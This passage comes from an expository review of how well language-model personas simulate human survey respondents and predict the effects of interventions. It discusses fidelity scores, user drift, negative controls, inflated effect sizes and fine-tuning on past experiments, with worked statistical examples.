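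The researchers also tried to loosen the model's link between attitudes and behaviour, but this did not reliably reduce the error. Telling the model to infer the two separately raised the error in its predicted effects on tree planting by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less than opinion lowered the error by 2.1 points for the consensus message, barely changed it for a message about changing social norms, and raised it by 8.1 points for an exercise in which participants imagined their future selves. This general rule did not enable the model to predict which interventions would change behaviour.

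### How far the result reaches

Li and Ji repeated the analysis with two other climate experiments. One tested six ways of protecting 5,948 people in 12 countries against disinformation. The other told 14,837 people in 27 countries about the scientific consensus.

| Average error in points | Disinformation: individual answers | Disinformation: effects | Consensus: individual answers | Consensus: effects |
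|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 28.1 | 26.5 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Prompt with real answers | 21.1 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Prompt about values | 29.7 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the worst fit had the most accurate effects. But adding real answers in the disinformation experiment improved both the fit and the effects, so a better fit does not always make the effects less accurate. The contrast with regression also did not recur. The language models were worse than the regressions on both measures in the disinformation experiment, and about as good on both in the consensus experiment. The three experiments support the claim that fit is an unreliable guide to effects, but not the stronger claim that improving one generally worsens the other.

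The comparison with regression is also hard to interpret because Li and Ji describe the regressions in two ways. Their account of the methods describes a separate regression for each condition, which would require data from people who received each intervention. Nobody with an untested message would have that data. A supplementary table instead describes regressions fitted to the records from all 12 conditions together. If these did not include the intervention as a predictor, they would have predicted almost no effect, and the language models' errors were about twice those from assuming that no intervention had an effect. In either case, the regressions show that two methods can fit individuals equally well and differ greatly on effects, but not that a company could have used regression instead of personas.

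The prompt with real answers had a similar advantage. For a persona that received an intervention, the six examples came from real people in the same country who had received the same intervention. A developer with a new message would not have such examples. The examples should have made the effects more accurate, so the result doesn't show what would happen with examples from untreated people only.

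The human results are also noisy, because the average group had only about 80 people (59,508 people split across 62 countries and 12 conditions). If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is about what the regression errors for belief suggest, chance alone would shift a country's measured effect by about 2.5 points on average. The regressions' errors of 3 points on belief and policy support were therefore close to the best any method could achieve. This noise would also weaken the correlation between fit and effect accuracy across countries, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.10.

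Developers who advertise a GSS score can also object that Li and Ji did not test one. Li and Ji mainly measured individual error, and they compared countries more than simulation systems. Their three models and three prompts are too few to establish whether systems with higher scores generally estimate effects more accurately. But their measure was in some ways more directly related to the effect than a GSS score would be, because it came from the same people answering the same questions that defined the effect. An average over questions about crime, religion and gun control is unlikely to predict the effect of a climate message better.

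All three models were small, Li and Ji did not fine-tune them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released much more capable ones. The sizes of the three models' errors are therefore a poor guide to how large the errors of current systems would be. But the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 also got the effect of the message about Americans' support for climate action wrong, this time by underestimating it.

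That model did better at predicting the same experiment's effect on people's intention to speak publicly about climate change. The human effect was 0.007 standard deviations and the simulated effect was 0.028, well within the margin of 0.10 that Shao and colleagues had set in advance. They note that a guess of no effect would also have passed. Two other models, Qwen and Gemma, passed despite predicting small effects in the opposite direction. Matching an effect close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a simulation can detect a larger one.

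Nearly all of this evidence concerns climate change. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) instead had people and models rate the accuracy of political headlines, with or without feedback from an AI. The models' ratings could correctly show whether the feedback had an effect and in which direction, but not necessarily how large the effect was or how much it varied between groups.

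### Is fidelity at least necessary?

The best reply to these objections is that matching survey answers is a necessary first test, even if passing it doesn't prove the predicted effects right. On this view, a low score shows that something is wrong, because a model that gets the number of people who book screenings wrong can hardly predict how a letter would change it.

This is not strictly true, since the simulator with the constant bias was 10 points off in each arm but had no effect error. A developer who required errors below 5 points would reject it and keep the simulator with the close fit. Suppose the letter's true effect were 1 point and both simulators made the same errors as before. The biased one would estimate an effect of 1 point and the close-fitting one 7. A health service that needed a rise of at least 2 points and trusted the close-fitting simulator would then send a letter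 that fell short of that.

However, a bias that stays exactly the same in both arms is a favourable case, and it is probably uncommon. One reason is that scales have limits. In the group discussions that Shao and colleagues simulated, the facilitator helped human groups bring up 2.9 more facts out of a possible 30. Groups simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5 already averaged 27.24 facts without the facilitator, so even a perfect simulated facilitator could have added only 2.76, less than the human effect.

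A wrong starting point can distort an effect even when it isn't at the end of the scale. Suppose a letter multiplies everyone's odds of booking by 1.5. If 40% would book without it, the share rises to 50%, an effect of 10 points. If 90% of the personas would book without it, the same change in the odds raises the share to only 93%. The simulation would then show less than a third of the real effect, even though it had the change in odds exactly right. The bias can also change if the letter leads the model to simulate a different kind of person, a problem called user drift.

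So it is worth checking whether simulated and real people have the same level of the target outcome without the intervention. This is a reason to compare their booking rates, but it gives much less reason to care about an average over 150 GSS questions.

A milder reply is that a good score should at least raise confidence somewhat, and some evidence supports this. Li and Ji found a slightly positive correlation across countries, and Park and colleagues' detailed personas scored higher on the GSS than the demographic ones and inflated effects less. How much a good score should raise confidence depends on how often systems that get intervention effects wrong also score well.

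Suppose, for illustration, that half of all systems have small effect errors, and that 90% of these pass a survey test, compared with 70% of the systems with large effect errors. Passing then raises the probability that a system's effects are accurate from 50% to 56%, while failing lowers it to 25%. With these numbers, a failure should worry a developer much more than a pass should reassure them. Adding another 150 survey questions would help little, because a system that answers the first 150 well without getting effects right will probably answer the new ones well too.

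## How an intervention can change who is being simulated

When a health service randomly chooses who receives a reminder letter, the people who receive it and those who don't are alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The letter cannot change this, because the recipients already had their ages, medical histories and opinions of doctors before it arrived.

Comparisons without random assignment lack this protection. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Better-off people can afford more books and regular dental care, so giving everyone shelves would not improve their gums. Wealth is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other.

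Running the same persona with and without the letter may simulate two different people, even though the identical description makes the comparison look even fairer than drawing lots. No description covers everything about a person, and the model fills the gaps from the rest of the prompt, which includes the letter in only one of the runs.

### One description, two people

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this *user drift*. Their example tests two AI health coaches on a simulated user described in the prompt only as a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses his exercise habits and physical condition in technical terms, and the other talks about physical activity more generally. Serious athletes have more technical conversations about exercise than other men, so the model may continue the first conversation as an athlete and the second as someone who rarely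 exercises. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may have been better, or he may be easier to please.

Let $L$ be the traits that the prompt states, $X$ all of the person's traits, stated or not, $A$ the intervention and $Y$ the outcome. In a randomised experiment, the average outcome under intervention $a$ among people who fit the description is

$$E[Y(a)\mid L]=\int E[Y\mid A=a,X,L]\;P(X\mid L)\,dX .$$

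The integral runs over every kind of person who fits the description and weights the average outcome for each kind by how common that kind is. In a simulation, the average is instead

$$E[Y\mid A=a,L]=\int E[Y\mid A=a,X,L]\;P(X\mid A=a,L)\,dX .$$

Only the weights differ. $P(X\mid L)$ is the mix of 30-year-old men in general, which is the same for both coaches. $P(X\mid A=a,L)$ is the mix of 30-year-old men who would typically be having that conversation.

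Language models learn from text about a world in which people's traits influence what happens to them, so a technical conversation is a clue that someone is an athlete. Using such clues also helps a model do well on surveys, as when it infers that a student probably has no workplace supervisor. In an experiment, however, the model also treats the intervention as a clue about the person, so the intervention changes traits that should have been fixed before it began.

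Suppose that half of all 30-year-old men are athletes, and that neither coach makes any difference to anyone's satisfaction.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied athletes | 40% | 40% |
| Satisfied inactive men | 80% | 80% |
| Athletes among real men | 50% | 50% |
| Satisfied real men | 60% | 60% |
| Athletes among simulated men | 80% | 30% |
| Satisfied simulated men | 48% | 68% |

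The simulation gives the general coach a 20-point advantage that comes entirely from drift. Drift can also reverse a real effect. If the technical coach raised satisfaction by 10 points among both athletes and inactive men, 58% of the simulated men would be satisfied with the technical coach and 68% with the general coach, so the company would drop the better one. In both cases, the model predicts perfectly how each kind of man responds, and the error comes only from simulating the wrong mix of men.

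### Questions that the intervention should not affect

A developer can't see which unstated traits a model has filled in, but can ask about some of them. Lin and colleagues borrowed a method for this from epidemiology, where Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term "negative control". If people who take a vitamin have fewer road accidents as well as fewer heart attacks, they are probably more careful than other people, and the vitamin may not have caused either difference. Road accidents are then a *negative control outcome*. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, such an outcome must be unaffected by the treatment and must share its sources of bias with the outcome of interest.

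For simulated users, Lin and colleagues chose traits such as race, citizenship and political party. After the intervention, they asked about each trait in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another. They then compared the answers under the two interventions by total variation distance. A health coach should not change a person's party, but if a persona answers "Democrat" in 60% of runs with one coach and 40% with the other, and "Republican" otherwise, the distance is 0.2.

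Small distances should be interpreted carefully, because random variation between runs makes the average distance positive even without drift. For a yes-or-no question with evenly divided answers, the average distance from this variation alone would be about 0.10 with 30 runs per intervention and about 0.25 with five. It is smaller when answers are more predictable, falling to about 0.06 with 30 runs if 90% of them give the same answer.

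To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues add traits to the description a few at a time:

1. They run each persona under both interventions and measure the distance on the negative controls.
2. If the average distance is too large, they ask about further traits, such as religion, in every run.
3. For each persona, they pick the answers from one run at random, drawing equally from the two interventions, and add them to the description.
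4. They start again with the longer description and no memory of the earlier conversations, until the distance is small enough or they reach a set limit.

Both runs of a persona now have the same religion, though not necessarily the one a representative survey would have given it. In the coaches example, this procedure would make 55% of the simulated men athletes (halfway between 80% and 30%), when the true share is 50%. Lin and colleagues found that the overall mix of some traits shifted as they added detail. They keep additions to a minimum partly for this reason, and partly because long descriptions cost more to run and can make a model perform worse.

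### Three tests with six models

The first test imitated a survey experiment. Lin and colleagues built each persona from the age and sex of a real Pew survey respondent. The persona read a statement calling for either more or less emphasis on border security, then rated reducing illegal immigration as a high or low priority. In the other two tests, a simulated user asked an AI agent to recommend a book or a film. The researchers instructed the agent to discuss a particular title with either a positive or a negative bias, and the user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it.

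Lin and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, Gemini 3 Flash, and two versions of Qwen3-30B. They used 100 personas with 30 runs per intervention, but could afford only 10 personas with five runs for Gemini, so its results are much noisier.

Lin and colleagues found substantial drift in all three tests, but the amount varied by model. In the film test, the two smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, hardly drifted. They suggest that weaker models draw fewer inferences from a conversation. If so, drift could get worse as models improve. These two models were also the worst at repeating their own persona's traits after a conversation about a book. But Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the survey test, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a small model.

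Adding traits usually reduced drift, but the effect depended on which traits were added. In the survey test, several models drifted more after Lin and colleagues added region, income, education and marital status, the details that developers most often put into personas. Religion and religious attendance tended to reduce drift, and questions written for the particular experiment reduced it further. For the immigration test, these included whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. In the book and film tests, drift fell clearly for many models but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B.

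Part of the measured reduction may not be real, because more detailed personas tend to give more predictable answers, which produce less noise. But the simulated effects also changed as Lin and colleagues added the first traits, then stabilized. One would expect this pattern if drift had been distorting the effects and the new traits had reduced it.

Some of the targeted questions asked about views that the statements themselves could change. One asked how the person saw immigration's impact on the local economy, and one of the two statements made an argument about that impact. A real reader might change their mind about it and give enforcement a lower priority as a result. If the description fixes the persona's view in both runs, it removes part of this real effect along with the drift. A developer should therefore add traits that the message could not plausibly change, such as occupation.

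### What the diagnostic cannot detect

A small distance on the negative controls doesn't prove that the simulated people stayed the same. In the book test, race and party barely changed for some models, yet the simulated effect kept changing as Lin and colleagues added traits. A conversation about a novel may turn a persona into a keen reader without changing its party. *Negative controls* (2023), an article on the method's limits, points out that biases can also cancel. A result near zero can therefore hide two errors in opposite directions.

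A large distance can also be misleading. In the survey test, Lin and colleagues also used how much priority personas gave to dealing with terrorism as a negative control. But one of the statements mentioned national security, which might make real people more concerned about terrorism. Race and citizenship are safer choices, though less closely related to the outcome. Some models refused to answer personal questions in many runs. If a model refuses under both interventions, the distance is small even if the persona changes.

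Lin and colleagues did not compare their simulated effects with those from a human experiment, so their results can't show whether reducing drift makes the estimates more accurate. Even without drift, simulated people could respond to the letter differently from real people. Using simulated outcomes in place of human ones therefore requires a further condition, surrogacy, which Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) discuss in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*.

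### Prices that change the shop

An earlier study, Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), did have human results to compare with. It varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice their regular level and asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired. All three numbers rose with the price. This makes sense if the price is a clue about the shop, but raising a price in an experiment doesn't change what the customer paid last time.

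Gui and Toubia then asked 991 Americans whether they would buy the products. The share who would buy fell as the price rose, as economists would expect. Among the simulated customers, the share first rose with the price and then fell.

They trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $5. Do you buy it?" could refer to what customers do when an experimenter sets the price at $5, or to what they do in shops where it happens to be $5. These questions have different correct answers, so even a perfect model would get one wrong if the same prompt were used for both.

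Adding demographic details made the simulated demand more realistic but did not fully correct it. Adding the competitor's price created a new error, in which simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competing drink and otherwise refused, whereas many real shoppers don't check the other price. Gui and Toubia attribute this error to *focalism*, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions.

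In a separate comparison with human answers, personas with 14 demographic traits had an average error of 22.5 points in the probability of buying. Adding one relevant trait, reluctance to spend money, cut the error to 9.7 points. When Gui and Toubia added 15 more traits, including risk aversion, financial literacy and personality, the error rose to 19.3 points. More detail can therefore make the simulated effects of a price change less accurate, even if it reduces drift.

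Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment's design, which researchers usually hide from human participants so that they behave naturally. The new prompt explained that the price was random and that the customer did not know this. This lowered the error for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 53.2 to 39.7 points, which is still far too large for setting a price. The new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's answer, while the old one told it to be the customer, so some of the improvement may come from the change of role.

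Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on people's answers about other kinds of products helped much more. Gui and Toubia then measured an error of 13.4 points with the old prompt and 11.3 points when they explained the randomisation in both training and testing.

### Stating a trait does not always fix it

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether a description can hold a trait constant. Without showing the personas a message, they changed one trait, such as willingness to take risks, and checked whether unrelated choices changed too, such as whether to pick a bright orange or a grey phone case.

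When the prompt gave the persona a clear preference on the unrelated matter, the choice rarely changed, shifting noticeably in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios across five models. When the prompt said the persona had no preference, the choice shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of scenarios, depending on the model. Longer life stories did not prevent these shifts. This matters for simulating populations because most people are indifferent about many things, and an accurate description of them must include that.

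Ren and colleagues also showed how this can distort an estimated effect. Personas without a colour preference chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund, each with a colour label. Making the persona risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised the share choosing the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid label, but by 69.5 points when it had the muted one. Three of the five models produced this gap. Two of those three correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the persona had no colour preference, yet the labels still affected their choices. A negative control based on asking personas about themselves could miss this kind of error.

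Unintended changes in behaviour don't always come from drift. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 GPT-4.1 personas played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The panel's average cooperation was within a broad human range in three of four conditions and just outside it in the fourth. Nakajima then reworded and moved one sentence about the chance of another round, without changing its meaning. Cooperation rose by 7 to 8 points, about as much as it did when the chance itself went from 10% to 90%. The study was small, with one model and six games per persona in each condition, and it did not test whether the wording changed who the model was simulating.

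### Why a GSS score cannot reveal drift

Developers calculate a GSS score from prompts with a persona's description and a survey question but no intervention. The score therefore depends on $P(X\mid L)$, while drift is the difference between $P(X\mid A=1,L)$ and $P(X\mid A=0,L)$. In the coaches example, suppose the model simulates athletes half of the time when no coach is in the prompt. The personas would then match a survey about exercise perfectly, and the mix of people simulated would stop matching the population only once a coach began to talk. Drift may explain some of the effect errors that Li and Ji found in simulations with a good fit.

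A high score could still be indirect evidence of less drift. Lin and colleagues began with only age and sex, so the model had to fill in almost everything else. Personas that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews leave fewer traits open, and they scored higher on the GSS. They may well drift less, but a developer would have to test this with the intervention in the prompt, especially since unrelated choices still shifted when Ren and colleagues added life stories.

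The GSS questionnaire could help with that test because it asks what religion people grew up in and how much schooling their parents had. A letter about cancer screening should change neither. A developer could ask the personas these questions with and without the letter, leaving the answers out of the personas' descriptions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the letter has changed who the model is simulating.

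## How well language models predict the results of real survey experiments

A developer can test whether personas predict the effects of interventions by comparing simulated effects with the results of past experiments on people. This is a more direct test than agreement with survey data, and language models have done surprisingly well on it.

### Seventy experiments with known results

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects in total. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before they saw the data, which makes it harder to publish only the comparisons that happened to work.

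For each experiment, Ashokkumar and colleagues described to GPT-4 a sample of hypothetical respondents that resembled the US population. They also gave it the messages and questions that real participants had seen, and had it estimate how the hypothetical respondents would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the estimated answers in two conditions.

Shao and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a strong correlation of 0.81 between predicted and measured effects across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. The average of many people's forecasts was about as accurate as GPT-4. Combining the two worked better than either alone, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, so GPT-4 and the human forecasters must have made partly different mistakes.

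Memory can't explain the high correlation. GPT-4 could have read about some of these experiments during training, but the correlation remained high for the many studies that nobody had published or posted when OpenAI stopped collecting its training data. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported a higher correlation for unpublished studies (0.90) than for the whole archive (0.85). Prominent open-weight models also did well, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

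This test will be harder to repeat with newer models because the results are now public. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, a 2026 test of AI forecasts, restricts its main analysis to experiments whose first documented findings appeared in 2026, but notes that some results may still have entered a model's training data. When Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about one of the climate experiments they were reconstructing, the model recognised it in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the published figure for Americans' support for climate action, so recognising a study doesn't always mean remembering its results.

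### Twice the real effect

GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley notes. The correlation doesn't reflect this. Suppose a simulator gets every effect exactly right except that it doubles it. Its predictions then have a perfect correlation with the human effects, but the squared error for each intervention is

$$(\hat{\tau}-\tau)^2=(2\tau-\tau)^2=\tau^2=(0-\tau)^2 ,$$

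which is the same error as predicting that the intervention does nothing.

Shao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than the error from predicting an effect of zero every time. When they multiplied all the predictions by a single factor, estimated from the other studies in the archive, the error was 66% lower. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained a lot of information about the effects but were on the wrong scale.

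This kind of correction is a simple form of calibration and requires human results. A correction that works for one model also may not work for another. In the experiment that told people how many Americans support climate action, all five models that answered the questions about other people's beliefs understated the message's effect. Their estimates ranged from −0.075 to 0.197 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 among people. Halving these estimates, as one might halve GPT-4's predictions, would have made most of them less accurate.

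If a model overstates every effect by the same factor, that doesn't change which of two reminder letters looks better, but it can make a letter look worth its cost when it isn't.

### Planning a study with an inflated effect

Many researchers would use simulated effects to plan a human experiment. Even though people still provide the final result, an inflated simulated effect leads to a study that is too small, because researchers choose the number of participants according to the effect they expect.

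Let $d$ be the expected effect in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, a study with two equal groups needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

participants in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula squares $d$, an effect overstated 2 times makes the study 4 times too small, and an effect overstated 4.9 times makes it about 24 times too small. The median inflation was 4.9 for the most detailed personas that Park and colleagues tested in five experiments.

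The table shows what happens if the true effect is 0.20.

| Expected effect | Participants per group | Chance of a significant result | Smallest estimate that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (correct) | 400 | 81% | 0.14 |
| 0.40 (2 times too large) | 100 | 29% | 0.28 |
| 0.98 (4.9 times too large) | 17 | 9% | 0.67 |

With 17 people per group, the study will probably find no significant effect, and the researchers may abandon a message that works. If they do get a significant result in the right direction, their estimate will be at least 0.67, more than three times the true effect. That would seem to support the simulation's prediction of 0.98, but a study this small can't produce a significant estimate close to the true effect.

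A researcher can avoid the problem by basing the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter for the decision. The simulation can still help them decide which messages to include.

### Choosing between messages in the same experiment

A high correlation across many experiments can also hide poor predictions within each one. In this invented example, researchers tested three messages about each of three topics. The numbers are effects in percentage points.

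| Subject | Human effects of messages A, B and C | Simulated effects of messages A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Parking charges | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Vaccination | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6 |
| Recycling | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |

The correlation between human and simulated effects across all nine messages is 0.92. The simulator correctly predicts that opinions about recycling are easier to change than opinions about parking charges. But it reverses the order of the messages within each subject, so a council that followed it would always choose the least effective message.

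GPT-4's real predictions were surely not this bad within experiments. But an organisation usually has one subject and several possible messages, and the overall correlation doesn't measure how well a model chooses between them. Megastudies are closer to that situation because researchers test many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome and with the same control group. Ashokkumar and colleagues also compared predictions with 606 effects from 15 megastudies. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

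Part of the drop may come from noise in the human results. If the true effects of the interventions have a standard deviation of $s$ and the megastudy measures each with a standard error of $e$, then even perfect predictions would have an expected correlation of only about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

with the measured effects. If both are 1 point, this is 0.71. Interventions in the same megastudy often have similar effects, so noise matters more there than in a collection of experiments on different subjects.

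Simulated effects can be useful even if they correlate only weakly with true ones. Suppose a health service has ten draft letters whose true effects average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A letter picked at random raises bookings by 3 points on average, and the best of the ten by about 4.5. If the correlation between simulated and true effects is only 0.4, the letter with the largest simulated effect will raise bookings by about 3.6 points on average, a gain of 0.6 points over a random pick for very little money. The service could gain more by testing the three or four letters with the largest simulated effects on people.

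Hullman and colleagues caution that a simulated ranking may separate good letters from bad ones without distinguishing first place from second. Only comparisons with human results can show how fine a distinction is reliable in a given field. They suggest that laboratories routinely report how they used simulations to choose interventions, along with the human results that followed.

The ability to rank messages also has harmful uses. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing collection.

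### Effects in different groups

GPT-4 predicted effects fairly well across demographic groups, but Bickley reports some differences in accuracy, with better predictions for white and Republican samples. A developer who plans to test messages on other groups should therefore check the predictions for those groups separately.

A model can predict results well within every group without predicting how the groups differ. Suppose a simulator predicts the same effect for women and men in every experiment. If some experiments have much larger effects than others for both sexes, its predictions can still correlate well with the results for each sex. But it would never identify a letter that works only for women.

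Experiments with interactions test this more directly. In an interaction, the size of one effect depends on something else, such as the reader's sex or a second feature of the message. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* summarises work by Cui, Li and Zhou in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychological experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies found none. A model that exaggerates every effect will reproduce many real ones, so its replication rate means little unless its false-positive rate is also known.

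### When predicting no effect also counts as a match

Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the climate message's near-zero effect on people's intentions, but so would a guess of no effect. Shao and colleagues also looked for this problem in GPT-4's predictions. The test they used sets a margin in advance, such as 0.20 standard deviations, and counts a match if the 90% confidence interval for the effect error lies entirely within that margin. In symbols, with $E$ for the effect error, $SE_E$ for its standard error and $\delta$ for the margin, the simulation passes when

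$$|E| + 1.645\,SE_E < \delta .$$

A prediction of zero effect for every intervention can also pass this test. If the human effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, the left side for this prediction is about 0.13, which passes. If the human effect is 0.30, predicting zero fails, so a match is much more informative.

Shao and colleagues applied this test to the 156 comparisons from Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive.

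| Prediction | Matches within 0.20 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58 |
| No effect in every comparison | 72 |
| Random variation like GPT-4's around an effect of zero | 61 (expected) |
| GPT-4 after rescaling | 76 |

GPT-4 had fewer matches (58) than a rule that always predicts zero effect (72). Both matched in 42 comparisons, GPT-4 alone matched in 16, and the zero rule alone matched in 30.

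The other 84 comparisons provide better evidence, because a prediction of no effect fails in all of them. GPT-4 matched the human effect in 16. A model that ignored the interventions but had the same random variation would have matched 1.58 on average, so GPT-4 was responding to the content of the messages. After rescaling, GPT-4 matched 22. Shao and colleagues chose the margin and the analysis after the data were available, but the result changed little when they varied the details of the calculation.

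Counting how often predicted and human results agree on statistical significance has the same weakness. The human effect was not significant in 93 of the 156 comparisons, so someone who always predicted "not significant" would have been right 60% of the time. GPT-4's predictions matched the human results in 91 comparisons (58%) or 110 (71%), depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of those predictions.

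The size of the human experiments also limits how strict a test can be. For even a perfect simulation to pass, the human benchmark needs about 136 participants per group at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 540 at a margin of 0.10. At the 0.10 margin, 63% of the human results in the archive were too imprecise for any independent prediction to pass. A company that promises errors below 0.10 standard deviations therefore needs larger human experiments than most of these to support the claim.

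Shao and colleagues recommend checking separately whether a simulation responds to the intervention as theory predicts. In the climate experiment, people who had underestimated others' support the most should change their beliefs the most when they learn the true figure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced this pattern closely. For each standard deviation by which a person's earlier estimate was lower, the message's effect on beliefs was 0.162 standard deviations larger in the simulation and 0.182 larger among people. However, the average change in the simulation was far too small. A developer could have learned something from this simulation about which people would respond most strongly, but would have been misled about the size of the response.

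### Training on past experiments

Training on the results of many experiments might help a language model whose predictions are informative about effects but on the wrong scale. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose, SocSci210, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, along with each participant's demographic details and experimental condition. The experiments come from a US programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples for researchers in several disciplines.

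Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. For each question in each condition, they measured the distance between the simulated and human answer distributions, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Source of the answers | Average distance from the human answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess across the scale | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
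| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Random resample of the human answers | 0.125 |

Before training, the Qwen model was no better than a uniform guess. Training reduced its distance from the human data by 26% on held-out experiments, to less than GPT-4o's. The resample shows roughly how much distance random variation in the human data would produce. Training also lowered the accuracy of Qwen's predictions for individuals from 72.9% to 69.5%, which is common when a model's predictions become more realistically spread.

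The gains were larger when Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the conditions and tested it on the remaining conditions from the same experiments. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063, below the 0.090 for a resample of the human answers. This resembles the situation of an organisation that has tested several messages and wants to predict the effect of another.

But distance from the human answers in each condition still measures fit, not effects. A model could also do well on the test with new conditions without predicting any effects. Suppose it learns how people answer a question under the old messages, then gives the same distribution of answers for every new message. If most messages have small effects, its answers will be close to the human ones in every condition, even though it predicts that the new messages make no difference. Comparing the model with a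 uniform guess doesn't reveal this problem. The model would have to beat the average of the human answers in the old conditions, and its predicted effects would have to be accurate too.

Another approach is to predict a new effect from past experiments without simulating any participants. *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments to Link Studies, Reconcile Conflicts* (2026) describes ExAtlas, a system that looks for earlier studies whose combined results bear on a new one. In a test on management and psychology experiments, its predictions had smaller errors and ranked the effects better than those from Cui, Li and Zhou's synthetic participants. The comparison covers only effects that ExAtlas could derive from other experiments. Where such experiments exist, a developer should show that personas improve on the predictions made from them.

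### Predicting a result and simulating it

Researchers can also forecast an experiment without personas by describing the study to a language model and asking which way the effect will go. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, compared this method with simulation on 30 tasks based on classic human studies. In the simulations, personas with different ages, education levels and personality traits interacted over several rounds. Depending on the task, they could contribute money, punish each other, make offers or vote. The researchers compared the group's results with and without a change to one feature of the situation, such as a penalty or the information available.

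They tested eight models, with five samples of personas for each task. The table shows four of the models. Some simulations produced no difference, so the last two columns don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Correct direction when asked directly | Correct direction in simulation | Opposite direction in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 66% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 59% | 29% |
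| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 53% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76% | 49% | 35% |

Zheng and colleagues summarise each result by subtracting the share of predictions in the opposite direction from the share in the correct direction. GLM-5.3 scored highest with both methods, at 0.847 when asked directly and 0.453 in simulation. All eight models scored higher when asked directly.

The proposed explanation is a *bias cascade*, in which errors build up across simulated people's beliefs, their actions and other people's reactions. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a change in the situation raises the share who believe that cooperation is beneficial from 25% to 75%, among both real and simulated people. The real people cooperate only if they believe it is beneficial, so their cooperation rises by 50 percentage points, while the simulated people always cooperate, so their behavior doesn't change.

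When people interact, a simulation can get an intervention's effect wrong even if each person's choices look right individually. Suppose two people try to choose the same option, and each independently picks either of two options half of the time. They match in 50% of rounds. If one person can see the other's choice and copies it, they match every time. If a simulated person does the opposite of what the partner chose, they never match. Each individual still picks each option half of the time in both cases, so comparing individual choices would show no difference. But seeing the partner's choice raises the match rate by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by 50 points in the simulation.

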